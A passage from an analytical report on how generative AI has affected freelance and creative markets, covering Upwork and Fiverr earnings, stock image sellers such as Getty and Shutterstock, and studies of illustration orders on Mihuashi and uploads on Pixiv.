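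Accounts of the same project differ on whether freelancers moved towards larger contracts. Knowledge at Wharton describes a version with 312,143 freelancers, in which established freelancers submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids while total earnings and contracts on the platform stayed steady. In fields such as software, where demand held up better but more competitors arrived, they put a smaller share of their bids on jobs worth over $1,000. Higher-skilled freelancers were especially likely to do this. In the published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, freelancers with greater AI exposure moved towards higher-value contracts, though highly skilled ones were less likely to do so.

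The two accounts can both be true, since one describes fields where competition grew and the other compares freelancers by AI exposure. In both, skilled freelancers didn't lead a move to larger projects. The published paper's explanation is that people who have invested heavily in one specialty find it harder to change. Skilled freelancers may also have been bidding on large contracts already, which would leave them less room to move up. The data cover bids, so they don't show who won the work.

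The published paper also finds that highly skilled freelancers were less likely to reduce their activity. This makes it more plausible that most of the closed accounts missing from Siddiq and Zhang's data belonged to weak freelancers, in which case their study would overstate how much the gap narrowed.

### A smaller premium and less elite work

Siddiq and Zhang's "demand premium" is a lead in the number of contracts, whatever each contract is worth. A legal translator who replaced ten $50 jobs with one $5,000 job would appear to have lost 90 percent of their demand while earning ten times as much. Upwork reports that large projects have grown, so some freelancers may be making this kind of switch. Hui and colleagues do measure earnings, but only until April 2023.

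Contract counts can also miss a drop in earnings. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on accounts from thirty freelancers in Bangladesh. These suggest that when clients use the same AI tools as freelancers, the shorter working time becomes the basis for the price. A freelancer could then win as many contracts as before but earn less from each.

A loss counts as hollowing out only if it lasts and falls on the high end of the market. Siddiq and Zhang's results are good evidence that the loss of contracts in work exposed to AI has lasted, since it was larger in the year to March 2026 than over the whole period. They are weaker evidence that the best freelancers lost proportionally more than others. The total earnings of strong and weak freelancers in each category up to 2026 would be a much better test, but neither study reports them.

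Even if Upwork's best freelancers clearly lost income, top illustrators and translators elsewhere might not have. About a third of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' sample had the Top Rated badge. The average posted rate was $28 an hour, and average earnings on the platform were about $180 a month, including months without work. An illustrator whom magazines commission by name, or a certified court translator with private clients, may never have had an Upwork profile.

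## Freelance platforms' own accounts

Upwork and Fiverr are listed companies that report to investors every quarter. Their figures now run to September 2026, three years beyond the studies of job posts. The reports show how many clients bought something and how much those clients spent, but not how much individual freelancers earned.

### What the two companies reported

On Fiverr, freelancers mostly sell packages at a set price, such as a logo or a short article. Edgeman (2026) reports in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* that marketplace revenue, which comes mainly from fees on these sales, fell by 24.7 percent to $55.4 million in the third quarter of 2026. Over the preceding twelve months, the number of active buyers fell by 25.8 percent to 2.4 million, while average spending per buyer rose by 12.9 percent to $373. The table compares these figures with those Fiverr (2025)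 published a year earlier.

| Twelve months to September | Active buyers | Spending per buyer | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 million | $295 | $1.10 billion |
| 2025 | 3.3 million | $330 | $1.09 billion |
| 2026 | 2.4 million | $373 | $0.90 billion |

Between 2024 and 2025, higher spending per buyer made up for almost all of the spending lost as the number of buyers fell. In the following year, total spending fell by about a sixth. Business was shrinking faster by the end of that year, with revenue in the last three months down by almost a quarter.

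Upwork's average client spends more than ten times as much as Fiverr's average buyer. Upwork's main measure is gross services volume, the total that clients spend through the platform. This was $914 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Upwork, 2026), down from $1.02 billion a year earlier (Quartr, *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, 2026).

| Quarter | Client spending | Change from a year earlier | Growth in AI-related work |
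|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.02 billion | +2% | 53% |
| First, 2026 | $986 million | −0.2% | Over 40% |
| Second, 2026 | $966 million | −3.6% | 22% |
| Third, 2026 | $914 million | −10% | 55%, on a different measure |

In its second-quarter release, Upwork (2026) counted 763,000 active clients, 4 percent fewer than a year earlier, who had spent an average of $5,230 each over twelve months, or $3.99 billion in total. Replacing the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026 gives a total of about $3.88 billion for the twelve months ending that quarter. Average spending per client rose to $5,418 over the same period, so the number of clients must have fallen to about 717,000.

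### The companies' explanation

Both companies say that AI is absorbing small, simple jobs while larger projects grow. According to MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told investors that clients were using AI tools for simple tasks instead of hiring freelancers, and that this was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The company had used a language model to sort the tasks in its jobs by whether AI could do them. It concluded that about 10 percent of client spending was at high risk, down from 11 percent a year earlier, and that most of this spending was on the smallest jobs. Brown argued that the remaining work is safer as those jobs disappear.

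Brown also describes new kinds of work in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Upwork Inc Earnings Call* (2026), saying that more clients are asking freelancers to finish something they began with AI, for instance by turning a rough AI-coded website into a working one or making an AI translation sound human. Some of these clients may never have hired anyone before, which would expand the market, but others may previously have paid a freelancer for the whole job.

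Fiverr's chief financial officer, Esti Levy-Dadon, likewise blamed the loss of buyers mainly on shrinking demand for cheap, routine work. Projects worth $1,000 or more made up 16 percent of the value of completed orders in the twelve months to September 2026, up from 15 percent in the twelve months to June.

The companies are describing an up-market shift, and both cite higher spending per client as evidence of it.

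### Why spending per buyer can mislead

Spending per buyer could have risen only because lower-spending buyers left. Fiverr went from about 3.3 million buyers spending an average of $330 each to 2.4 million spending $373, a loss of 0.9 million buyers and roughly $194 million in spending. If the buyers who left had spent about $215 each, the average would have risen from $330 to $373 even if the remaining buyers spent no more than before.

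The result depends on how much the lost buyers used to spend:

| Lost buyers' average spending | Remaining buyers' average, 2025 | Remaining buyers' average, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $416 | $373 | −10% |
| $215 | $373 | $373 | 0% |
| $300 | $341 | $373 | +9% |

This complicates the companies' claim that the work they are losing is small and cheap. The less the lost buyers used to spend, the more the remaining buyers must have cut back to produce the fall in total spending. If the typical lost buyer had bought only a $100 logo, Fiverr's remaining buyers would be spending 10 percent less than before, even though the published average rose by 13 percent. This calculation leaves out new buyers, who replace some of those who leave, so it can't show what any particular group did.

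By the same calculation, Fiverr's remaining buyers probably did increase their spending in the previous year. Between September 2024 and September 2025, Fiverr lost about 436,000 buyers but only about $13 million of spending, or about $30 per lost buyer, and most of those who left had probably spent more than that.

The clients Upwork lost between June and September 2026 would need to have spent about $2,300 each to account for the whole decline in spending on the platform. A client who had bought two or three contracts under $500 would have spent much less than that. If most of the lost clients were like this, the remaining clients also reduced their spending.

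Brown told investors that the increase was "not just a mix shift", and said that the average hourly contract had reached a record 100 hours. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* similarly took the higher average as a sign that the remaining clients were buying more substantial work. But the average would also rise if short contracts disappeared and the rest stayed the same length.

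### Whether large projects grew

Growth in the dollar value of large projects would be better evidence. Large projects made up 16 percent of spending on Fiverr, or about $143 million. That is an increase over the previous year only if they made up less than about 13 percent of the $1.09 billion buyers spent that year.

Large projects' share of spending rose by a point from the preceding quarter while their value, by a rough estimate, hardly changed. Judging by Fiverr's revenue and the percentage of each order it keeps, buyers spent about $0.97 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. Large projects were 15 percent of that, or about $145 million. Because Fiverr rounds the shares, the true change in value could be several percent in either direction.

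Edgeman reports growth in the mid-teens over a year for projects of $1,000 or more in Fiverr's two strongest categories, programming and technology, and graphics and design. Large graphics projects grew even though image generators are so cheap. Large projects in other categories did worse, and growth in the two strongest slowed in the third quarter.

Upwork reported 7 percent more contracts worth at least $100,000, which a loss of small jobs can't produce. Spending per contract also rose, by 9 percent, but losing small jobs would raise that average even if larger contracts didn't grow. Total spending fell by about $106 million, and contracts under $500 are unlikely to account for all of it, because that would take at least 212,000 fewer of them in a single quarter. Upwork receives about 3 million job posts a year, or 750,000 a quarter, and many posts on freelance platforms never lead to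 a hire. Spending on medium-sized contracts therefore probably fell too, which doesn't fit a simple account in which AI takes the smallest jobs and everything above them grows.

Two of the company's other examples of growth are weaker than they look. Spending through Business Plus, its plan for small and medium-sized businesses, rose by 132 percent and reached 8 percent of the total. But only 40 percent of the plan's active clients had made their first Upwork purchase through it, so much of the increase may have come from existing clients changing plans. Upwork also expects spending through Lifted, its subsidiary for large companies, to grow by more than 30 percent in 2026, but that forecast includes WorkMotion, a business Upwork has just agreed to buy. Revenue from large companies fell by 2 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

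Large projects aren't always high-tier work either. A $1,000 project may be a week of expert design or 100 hours of data entry at $10 an hour.

### AI-related work

Work that involves AI is Upwork's clearest growth area, although the company changed how it measures this work. In the second quarter, it counted jobs whose posts asked for AI, and spending on these was up 22 percent, much less than in earlier quarters. In the third quarter, it instead reported spending on "AI-skilled talent", which was up 55 percent, to $112 million. Freelancers with AI skills can also do jobs unrelated to AI, so the higher figure doesn't show that growth in AI-related jobs recovered.

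The increase from about $72 million to $112 million also implies that spending on all other freelancers fell by roughly 15 percent. Both changes may be exaggerated, because when a web developer adds AI to a list of skills, the developer's income may move from one group to the other without any client buying anything new. Brown argues that Upwork instead undercounts AI work, because nearly half of surveyed freelancers said their latest job involved AI, while only 16 percent of such jobs mentioned it in the post. But if using AI has become that common, the label "AI-related" is little help in judging whether the demand is new.

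Upwork estimates that AI threatens 11 percent of spending, which was about $109 million a quarter in early 2025. To cause the overall $106 million fall in spending by itself, AI would have had to eliminate nearly all of that work, and more than all of it if AI-related work was growing at the same time. Either AI can replace more work than Upwork's classification suggests, or other things were also reducing demand.

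### Search, the economy and company strategy

Lost search traffic is one of those other things. Brown said that Google had changed its results pages so that far fewer searches sent people to any business's website, which had reduced the number of new clients. Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, said, "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem". The company expects the pressure to last into 2027. AI assistants are part of the cause, because people ask them questions they used to type into a search engine. But a restaurant owner who never reaches Fiverr may still hire an illustrator elsewhere, so a buyer lost to the platform isn't necessarily lost to freelancers.

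If search were the main cause, existing clients would keep buying small jobs much as before, and most of the loss would be in first-time buyers. Fiverr also blames search for slower growth in its large projects, not just for losses in the low tier.

A weak economy hurt the same small clients that were most likely to try AI. Upwork's customers complained of inflation, tariffs, energy prices and high interest rates, and some said their own customers were spending their money on food and petrol instead. Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Citizens JMP Technology Conference 2026 summary* (2026) reported that, by March 2026, jobs under $300 were particularly weak and job openings in technology and professional services were at their lowest non-recession level since 2003. In 2025, Fiverr's management had already mentioned an uneven economy and a decline among small and medium-sized businesses, according to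 Barchart's *5 revealing analyst questions from fiverrs q3 earnings call*.

These causes are hard to separate, even in principle. Upwork's chief financial officer, Erica Gessert, said that some of the smallest customers were turning to AI tools because money was tight. They might have kept hiring freelancers in a stronger economy, or gone without help if AI tools hadn't been available. Brown said that worries about war were also reducing the number of higher-value contracts from late February 2026.

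The companies also chose to pursue larger clients. Upwork partly attributes its drop in clients to its own "strategy to focus on client value over volume." Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) describes Fiverr as focusing aggressively on more complex projects, and Edgeman reports that sales and marketing was one of Fiverr's two largest areas of savings in the third quarter. A platform that spends less on attracting small buyers will probably have fewer of them, regardless of what AI can do.

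Company totals have no comparison group, so they can't show how much each cause contributed. The studies of job posts had one, and losses were larger in work more exposed to AI, so AI probably explains a good part of the decline. Quarterly figures for small jobs by category would help update that evidence, because a weak economy should reduce small orders for both video editing and product descriptions, while AI should reduce orders for descriptions more.

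### How far to trust the companies

Upwork and Fiverr have a strong interest in the claim that they are moving up-market. If only cheap work is disappearing, the decline should end once that work has gone, and investors can expect a smaller but more profitable business. The decline has no obvious end if better-paid work is leaving too.

Upwork's recent forecasts are a reason for caution. In November 2025, Upwork (2025) announced a return to growth in client spending. Statementdog's *Upwork Inc (UPWK) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of that month's investor call, records Brown's expectation that growth would continue and speed up in 2026. Instead, spending fell in each of the first three quarters of 2026, by more each time. FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026) reports that the company's fourth-quarter guidance implies revenue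 12.8 percent lower than a year earlier.

The companies have much less reason to exaggerate their losses at the bottom of the market. Both say that small, cheap jobs are disappearing, and Fiverr's loss of a quarter of its buyers in one year is consistent with that. Paid human work in the low tier therefore appears to be shrinking. The low tier as a whole may still be growing, because the companies' accounts leave out people who use AI to make their own logos and menu pictures.

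## Stock images: sales, entry and exit

Data from freelance platforms don't cover clients who start generating their own pictures. Stock image sites are more informative because some sell AI-generated pictures alongside human-made ones, so researchers can count both. Most of the figures below are counts of images, sellers or downloads, and only those from company accounts are amounts of money.

### The microstock price collapse

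Stock photography prices had already collapsed once, in the 2000s, when microstock sites undercut the traditional agencies. Getty Images and Shutterstock's *Response to Decision on Relevant Merger Situation and Substantial Lessening of Competition* (2025) attributes the change to online shopping and smartphones, which let huge numbers of amateurs and semi-professionals sell pictures, often the same ones on several sites. The low tier clearly grew in number of images sold. Freepik, one of the cheaper sites, reported more than a billion paid downloads in 2023. Growth in spending is less certain, since a site charging $5 has to make 100 sales to match the revenue from one $500 licence.

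The high tier survived, at least as a business. In their response to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), written to persuade it to let them merge, the two companies say that premium and exclusive pictures still bring in most of Getty's revenue from "creative" images. The trade uses that name for pictures made for advertising and design rather than news. But Getty could have kept its revenue up while paying each photographer less. Without photographers' incomes from before and after the collapse, we can't tell from the microstock years whether cheap pictures hollowed out the high tier.

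The CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026) reports that a material proportion of customers switched between Getty's premium brand and Shutterstock. The companies also had a reason to present the two tiers as separate markets, since Getty sells mainly premium creative pictures and Shutterstock mainly cheap ones. The regulator found no strong evidence that customers regarded free pictures as a good alternative to paid ones, so a price of zero wasn't enough to attract them. Unlike a free stock site, an AI generator makes a picture to the buyer's own description.

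### A platform admits AI images

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock image platforms, which they don't name, as it began to accept AI-generated images. The platform announced the policy in December 2022 and put it into effect six months later. Sellers had to label every image made wholly or partly with AI or risk losing their accounts. The platform still barred AI from "editorial" pictures, which show real brands or illustrate news.

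That ban provided a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images by 62,124 sellers under 1,841 narrow search terms, and treated each term as a small market. In 395 of these markets the term was a brand, such as Starbucks or Gucci, so the ban ruled out AI for nearly all the images. The other markets, such as "tennis ball", were open to AI images.

According to the paper's introduction, sales in the open markets rose by 39 percent relative to the branded ones, the number of new images by 78 percent and the number of active sellers by nearly 90 percent. But the figures for sales and images are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to increases of about 48 and 119 percent.

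| Monthly outcome in open markets | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active sellers | +89% | −22% |
| New images that sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

Buyers could see the AI labels and still bought the images, although such labels count against images in experiments. For every 100 sales before the policy, there would be about 148 afterwards, roughly 68 of images made without AI and 80 of AI images. On these figures, about 32 of the 80 AI sales replaced sales of human work and the other 48 were additional, so the market grew while human work lost sales.

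However, the split depends on an assumption about when images sell. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so their main analysis assigns each sale to the month of upload. When they instead spread sales over later months, following a pattern observed in part of the data, total sales rose by only 13 percent, while sales of images made without AI still fell by 34 percent. Fewer than a third of AI sales would then be additional. In a version that matches each open market with a similar branded one, total sales rose by 26 percent and sales of images made without AI fell by 38 percent. The drop in sales of human work is much better established than the size of the growth in total sales.

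A fall in the number of sellers doesn't necessarily mean that people left the platform. An illustrator who switches from drawing to generating images is no longer counted among sellers who don't use AI, but may still be on the platform. A photographer who stops uploading can still earn money from old pictures.

Losses also began before the policy took effect. In the six months after the announcement, both new images and sales in the open markets fell by about 11 percent relative to the branded ones. Goldberg and Lam think that the coming competition put sellers off and that buyers lost interest because there were fewer new pictures, although they found no sellers announcing on the forums that they had quit. Image generators were also spreading elsewhere during those months. Buyers may have begun to generate their own pictures of tennis balls, which is easier than generating a usable picture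 of a real Starbucks. The comparison can't separate the effect of the platform's policy from the effect of what buyers could do elsewhere.

### Search and congestion

Adding many new images can raise or lower total sales, because buyers have to find the picture they want. In Goldberg and Lam's model of this, each seller either offers one image, made with or without AI, or stays out of the market. Buyers are more likely to visit the platform if its images tend to suit them and if there are many to choose from. Each visitor sees one image at random and buys it if it suits them.

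In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 potential buyers and 1,000 potential sellers. A human-made image suits a visitor 30 percent of the time. The share of potential buyers who visit equals the average chance that an image suits them plus the share of potential sellers on the platform. At first there are 200 human sellers. After the platform admits AI, there are 160 human sellers and 240 sellers who use AI.

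| Case | Buyers who visit | Total sales | Sales per seller | Sales by human sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI images | 500 | 150 | 0.75 | 150 |
| AI images suit 30% of visitors | 700 | 210 | 0.53 | 84 |
| AI images suit 5% of visitors | 550 | 83 | 0.21 | 66 |

In the last row, the platform is congested. More people visit because there are more images, but they mostly find bad ones, and total sales fall by almost half. If AI images suited buyers far more often than human ones did, sales per seller would rise instead and nearly everyone would switch to AI. The real platform most resembles the middle row, with higher total sales and a smaller share of images sold.

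To rule out congestion, Goldberg and Lam also had to show that quality hadn't dropped. They trained a model on images from before the policy to predict whether an image would sell, based on the picture and its tags. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model scores the one that sold higher about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. After the policy, the average score of new images rose by 0.45 from 49.4. The average score of images that buyers chose rose by 0.35, almost entirely because of AI images.

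These changes are small, and the score reflects what buyers liked before AI. It may well not account for badly drawn hands or for buyers tiring of a certain glossy look, and sellers could raise it by writing better tags. Still, the platform's own quality ranking improved too, so there is little sign that AI images lowered average quality. New images also became slightly more varied, with the spread within each market growing by about 6 percent.

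Goldberg and Lam conclude that mostly low-quality sellers left, but their figures on market concentration complicate this. They use an index that adds up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Among images made without AI, the index rose by 539 points from an average of 1,400. Losing people who sold almost nothing would barely have changed it, and they acknowledge that some of the sellers who left had a material share of their markets.

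### Pictures of people and pictures for niche subjects

Goldberg and Lam split the open markets by whether they mainly contain pictures of people and, separately, by whether they had more than 374 images before the policy. The table shows their coefficients converted to percentages.

| Open markets | All new images | New images made without AI | All sales | Sales of images made without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
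| Mainly people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% |
| Mainly other subjects | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% |
| Small | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |

A picture of a person needs a signed release, which may be hard to supply for a generated face that happens to resemble someone. But photographers have to hire models, so AI saves more money on pictures of people than on still lifes. The large increase in AI images of people suggests that this saving mattered more than the difficulty with releases. Photographers and illustrators of people cut their output a little less than others, and Goldberg and Lam take this as a sign that releases and labels help human and AI work to coexist. But sales of human work fell by about a third whether or not the pictures showed people, so those who depicted people did not keep more of their buyers.

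Total sales rose most in small markets, those for subjects with few pictures, which is better evidence of market expansion. This suggests that buyers had wanted more pictures of these subjects but nobody had found it worthwhile to make them. If the pictures had been scarce because hardly anybody wanted them, the extra AI images would have gone unsold.

Smaller niche markets are "particularly at risk", according to the paper's abstract. Two results fit this: AI's share of new images grew more in small markets than in large ones, and the share of human-made images that sold fell by 7.2 percentage points in small markets, compared with 4.2 in large ones. But the total loss in sales of human-made images was much bigger in large markets, where photographers were already competing to sell images of the same subjects.

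### What the sales counts leave out

Every image on the platform costs the same, so the study can't show whether buyers became less willing to pay extra for better work. It can't measure spending either, because buyers pay a monthly fee for a set number of images and may not have been using them all. On a $30 plan for ten images, a seller earns about $1 for each image the buyer uses. Losing these sales matters to people who live on thousands of them, but many microstock sellers are amateurs, so this is largely competition within the low tier.

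Some of the extra sales may have come from rival sites. The platform makes its own AI tools and may have attracted customers who wanted AI pictures with clear usage rights, but Goldberg and Lam can't track individual buyers across sites. If all the extra sales came from rivals, the stock image market as a whole didn't grow.

Buyers might also have moved from branded to open markets. Someone who used to license a photograph of a Starbucks could have chosen an AI picture of a generic café instead. This would add a sale to the open group and take one from the comparison group, exaggerating the growth. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis, comparing each open market with the branded markets whose pictures looked least like its own, and the results were broadly similar. But the two groups were already very different before the policy, when 82 percent of new images in branded markets sold, compared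 with only 24 percent in open ones.

The biggest omission is the buyer who generates a picture and never visits a stock site. Goldberg and Lam think their platform's customers are less likely to do this because they pay for reputable sourcing and copyright. That is less plausible now than it was in 2023. The CMA found that by May 2026 a material proportion of stock customers were using AI-generated or AI-modified content, and a quarter of those surveyed expected to use considerably more of it within two years.

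### Getty Images, Shutterstock and Adobe Stock

Company accounts, which do measure money, showed very uneven losses by 2026. Getty's figures come from its second-quarter results (Getty Images, 2026), and Shutterstock's come from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing.

| Company and quarter | Part of the business | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
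|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images, second quarter of 2026 | Creative | $127.4 million | −2.6% |
| | Editorial | $96.5 million | +9.2% |
| | Other | $5.2 million | −67% |
| Shutterstock, third quarter of 2026 | Content | $158.1 million | −19% |
| | Data, distribution and services | $15.8 million | −76% |

Shutterstock's subscribers fell from 1.06 million to 890,000 and its paid downloads from 111.7 million to 90.9 million. Content revenue per paid download was about $1.75 in both years. Shutterstock seems to have lost customers while its average price held steady, although the mix of customers could have changed without changing the average.

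Getty lost far less. Its chief executive, Craig Peters, blamed the loss on "continued pressure in Agency and iStock e-commerce" and said that business from large companies was still growing (Getty Images (2026)). iStock, Getty's cheaper brand, was still growing in the second quarter of 2024, according to MarketBeat (2024). The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026) reports that Getty's management blamed AI-driven changes in search for a drop in new iStock customers, and planned to move the brand towards premium products. If premium pictures are holding up while iStock and Shutterstock shrink, the cheap human-made tier is losing customers first, as the quality model predicts.

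Those customers could also have gone to other sellers of stock pictures. Adobe and the design company Canva include stock pictures in software that many designers already use. Getty Images and Shutterstock estimate Adobe Stock's revenue at $1.1 billion in 2024, compared with about $1.3 billion for their own creative images combined. They wanted the regulator, the CMA, to see Adobe as a powerful rival, but the CMA also found that Adobe's business had been growing relative to theirs. Some of their decline therefore came from customers switching to other sellers of stock pictures.

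Adobe also owns the image generator Firefly, which produced 7 billion items between April and September 2025. That is nearly 40 times Shutterstock's rate of paid downloads in the same period. Most of the Firefly items were surely drafts or experiments that nobody would have paid for, so the ratio is a very poor measure of lost sales.

Payments for training data softened the decline for a while. Shutterstock earned $104 million from licensing content to AI developers in 2023 or 2024 (the photo-industry site Kaptur gives both years) and expected $250 million by 2027. Kaptur questioned how long this could last, since developers don't need to pay again for pictures they have already used to train a model. In the third quarter of 2026, the entire segment that includes these payments brought in $15.8 million, and its decline accounts for more than half of Shutterstock's total loss of revenue. Such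 deals can be irregular, so one bad quarter doesn't prove that the market is over, but the payments haven't made up for the lost customers.

Getty and Shutterstock had hoped to cut costs by merging. In its first decision, in 2025, the CMA doubted that AI would put much pressure on them within two or three years. By May 2026 it had concluded that AI, Adobe and Canva would provide enough competition in stock images, partly because AI had kept improving during the investigation (CMA, *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*). It still required the sale of Shutterstock's whole editorial business, and Getty abandoned the $3.7 billion deal at the start of July (Ray 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*).

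Getty filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 October with about $1.46 billion of debt. Rijo (2026), in *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*, describes a plan that would pay photographers as usual, wipe out the shareholders and give the company to the Getty family and an investment arm of Koch. The court hearing is set for 14 December 2026. The filing is weak evidence that AI reduced demand for Getty's images, because the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $229.1 million, the same as two years earlier. Some of its debt carried interest of 14 percent, and ending the merger cost over $100 million. Shutterstock's 19 percent fall in content revenue is much stronger evidence of lost demand.

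### News photographs and legal protection

Sales of news, sport and entertainment pictures have held up. They made up 42 percent of Getty's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 38 percent a year earlier. The CMA found that media companies didn't regard even real photographs from social media as a good general alternative, because of doubts about authenticity, quality and licensing. But part of the year's growth may be temporary, because the men's football World Cup began in June 2026. Higher sales of these pictures also don't show that news photographers earn more.

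Legal protection, the other advantage of Getty's premium brand, looks less secure. Getty Images and Shutterstock told the CMA that most AI image companies now offer indemnification. A company can make this promise whether or not a person took the picture, so Adobe can offer it for generated images. Getty's business with large companies was still growing in 2026, but long subscriptions, custom research and news pictures could explain that growth just as well as indemnity.

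Expensive commercial photography is also exposed to AI when the client doesn't need a record of a real event. Kaptur reports that a French photographer lost a €15,000 campaign to an agency that offered to generate all of it. One case can't show how common such losses are, and this one wouldn't appear in a stock company's accounts because the client was commissioning pictures rather than licensing them. The client could presumably hold the agency responsible too, so being accountable for the work wasn't enough for the photographer to keep the job.

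## Illustration: commissions, uploads and artists' incomes

Usually only the client and the illustrator know the price of a commissioned illustration, so researchers have relied on indirect evidence. Orders on a Chinese platform rose sharply, uploads to a Japanese art site fell, US pay statistics barely changed, and many illustrators reported losses in surveys. These results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things.

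### Orders after the leak of an anime model

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* studies the leak of NovelAI's anime model. Hackers published the model in October 2022, and anyone could then run it at home for free. The paper uses orders from Mihuashi, a platform where clients post a brief with a price range and artists offer to take the job. It mainly compares *tachie*, full-length drawings of a standing character, with wallpaper, which the researchers thought the model was unlikely to draw well.

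After the leak, the average price of tachie orders fell by about 47 percent, the number of orders rose by about 235 percent and revenue rose by about 76 percent. The paper's abstract gives these changes as 64, 121 and 56 percent, but those figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, like some of Goldberg and Lam's. If they were percentages, revenue would have fallen by a fifth (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80). The converted figures are consistent with one another (0.526 × 3.35 = 1.76).

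| Outcome | Abstract | Converted | In weekly terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −64% | −47% | 647 yuan lower (about $92) |
| Orders | +121% | +235% | 140 more |
| Revenue | +56% | +76% | 56,674 yuan more (about $8,100) |

"Revenue" here means the lowest price each client offered, added up over all posted orders. Clients and artists completed only about a third of the orders, but revenue from completed orders also rose, by 97 percent.

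Mihuashi also distinguishes personal orders, which the client may not use commercially, from commercial ones. The growth was very uneven.

| Type of order | Price | Orders | Revenue | Extra revenue per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much | 41,244 yuan |
| Commercial | −9% | +48% | +34% | 21,116 yuan |

Working backwards from the coefficients suggests that clients posted fewer than ten personal tachie orders a week before the leak and about 110 afterwards. Commercial orders rose by only about ten a week, and roughly half of their estimated 48 percent increase comes from a fall in wallpaper orders, the comparison group.

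The average price therefore fell mostly because the mix of buyers changed. Commercial clients offered nearly as much as before, while many private clients arrived with about 320 yuan ($45) each to spend. This is the strongest evidence of low-tier growth in illustration, and it shows no loss of commercial orders. But because of the change in mix, it doesn't show that buyers order three times as much when artists halve their prices.

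The leaked model was free, yet it led people to commission human artists. The researchers suggest that a client and an artist have to revise a picture together, and that the model couldn't make small changes on request. Artists who used the model could also have worked faster and accepted lower-paid jobs, but the data don't show who used it. Some clients may have been following a craze for anime portraits. If the need for revisions was the main reason, that reason is weaker now that image generators can edit a picture in response to comments.

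Nearly all of the added revenue went to artists who were already on the platform. Those who had registered before October 2022 won 97.4 percent of completed orders after the leak and 98 percent of the revenue, so newcomers with AI tools didn't take over the market in those five months. But this group includes anyone with an older account, whether a busy professional, an occasional amateur or someone who had just switched to generating images. The researchers don't report earnings per artist, so a few fast workers could have collected most of the gain. The average completed order paid 39 percent less, so an artist would have needed about 64 percent more orders to earn the same, and would have worked longer hours if each drawing still took as much time.

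The study's statistical precision is illusory because the usual method of calculating standard errors breaks down with only one affected category and one comparison category. Some of the paper's standard errors are a few quadrillionths. Anything else that affected tachie orders that autumn, such as a promotion by the platform, would also count as an effect of the leak. A threefold rise in orders is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but its exact size and cause are much less certain than the paper suggests.

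### Uploads and attention on Pixiv

NovelAI had launched its image generator only three days before the leak. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses that launch to study Pixiv, the world's largest site for anime- and manga-style art. It follows about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted there before the launch, using data up to March 2023. Comic artists are the comparison group because comic characters have to keep the same hair and clothes from panel to panel, and the generator changed such details each time. In November 2022, AI images made up about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of comics.

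After the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent fewer posts relative to comic artists, or 11.3 percent fewer excluding AI-generated posts. The average illustrator had posted about 1.6 times a month, so the drop was roughly one post every six months. Fewer than 0.5 percent of established illustrators switched to posting mainly AI images, although others may have used AI for sketches without saying so. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90 percent of the AI content, and those who relied on AI averaged 15 posts a month.

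Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The first is a loss of attention. Pixiv users can bookmark pictures they like, and the site records the date. Bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 percent relative to comics. AI pictures competed for this attention, averaging 63 bookmarks a month in the first three months after upload, compared with 75 for human-made illustrations.

The second reason is direct competition, which varied greatly between subjects. Most posts on Pixiv are fan art of a franchise, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. Kim and colleagues measured this competition by dividing each franchise's monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by its monthly number of all illustrations before it. By their estimates, in a franchise where this ratio was 0.5, bookmarks would fall by about 45 percent more than in one with no AI illustrations, but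 uploads by only about 7 percent more. The result for bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the result for uploads is borderline significant. Competition from AI therefore explains the loss of attention much better than artists' decisions to post less.

Some illustrators adapted. Among the 15 percent whose usual descriptive tags were most popular with AI users, the share of such tags fell from about 20 to 18 percent. Illustrators working on the most affected franchises began to draw a slightly wider range of franchises.

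The comparison with comics could bias the estimates in either direction. If Pixiv users tired of AI illustrations turned to comics, comics would gain bookmarks and the estimated loss for illustrations would be too large. But about a fifth of the comic artists also posted many illustrations, so AI probably hurt some of the comparison group too, which would make the estimated fall in uploads too small.

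### Whether established artists lost more

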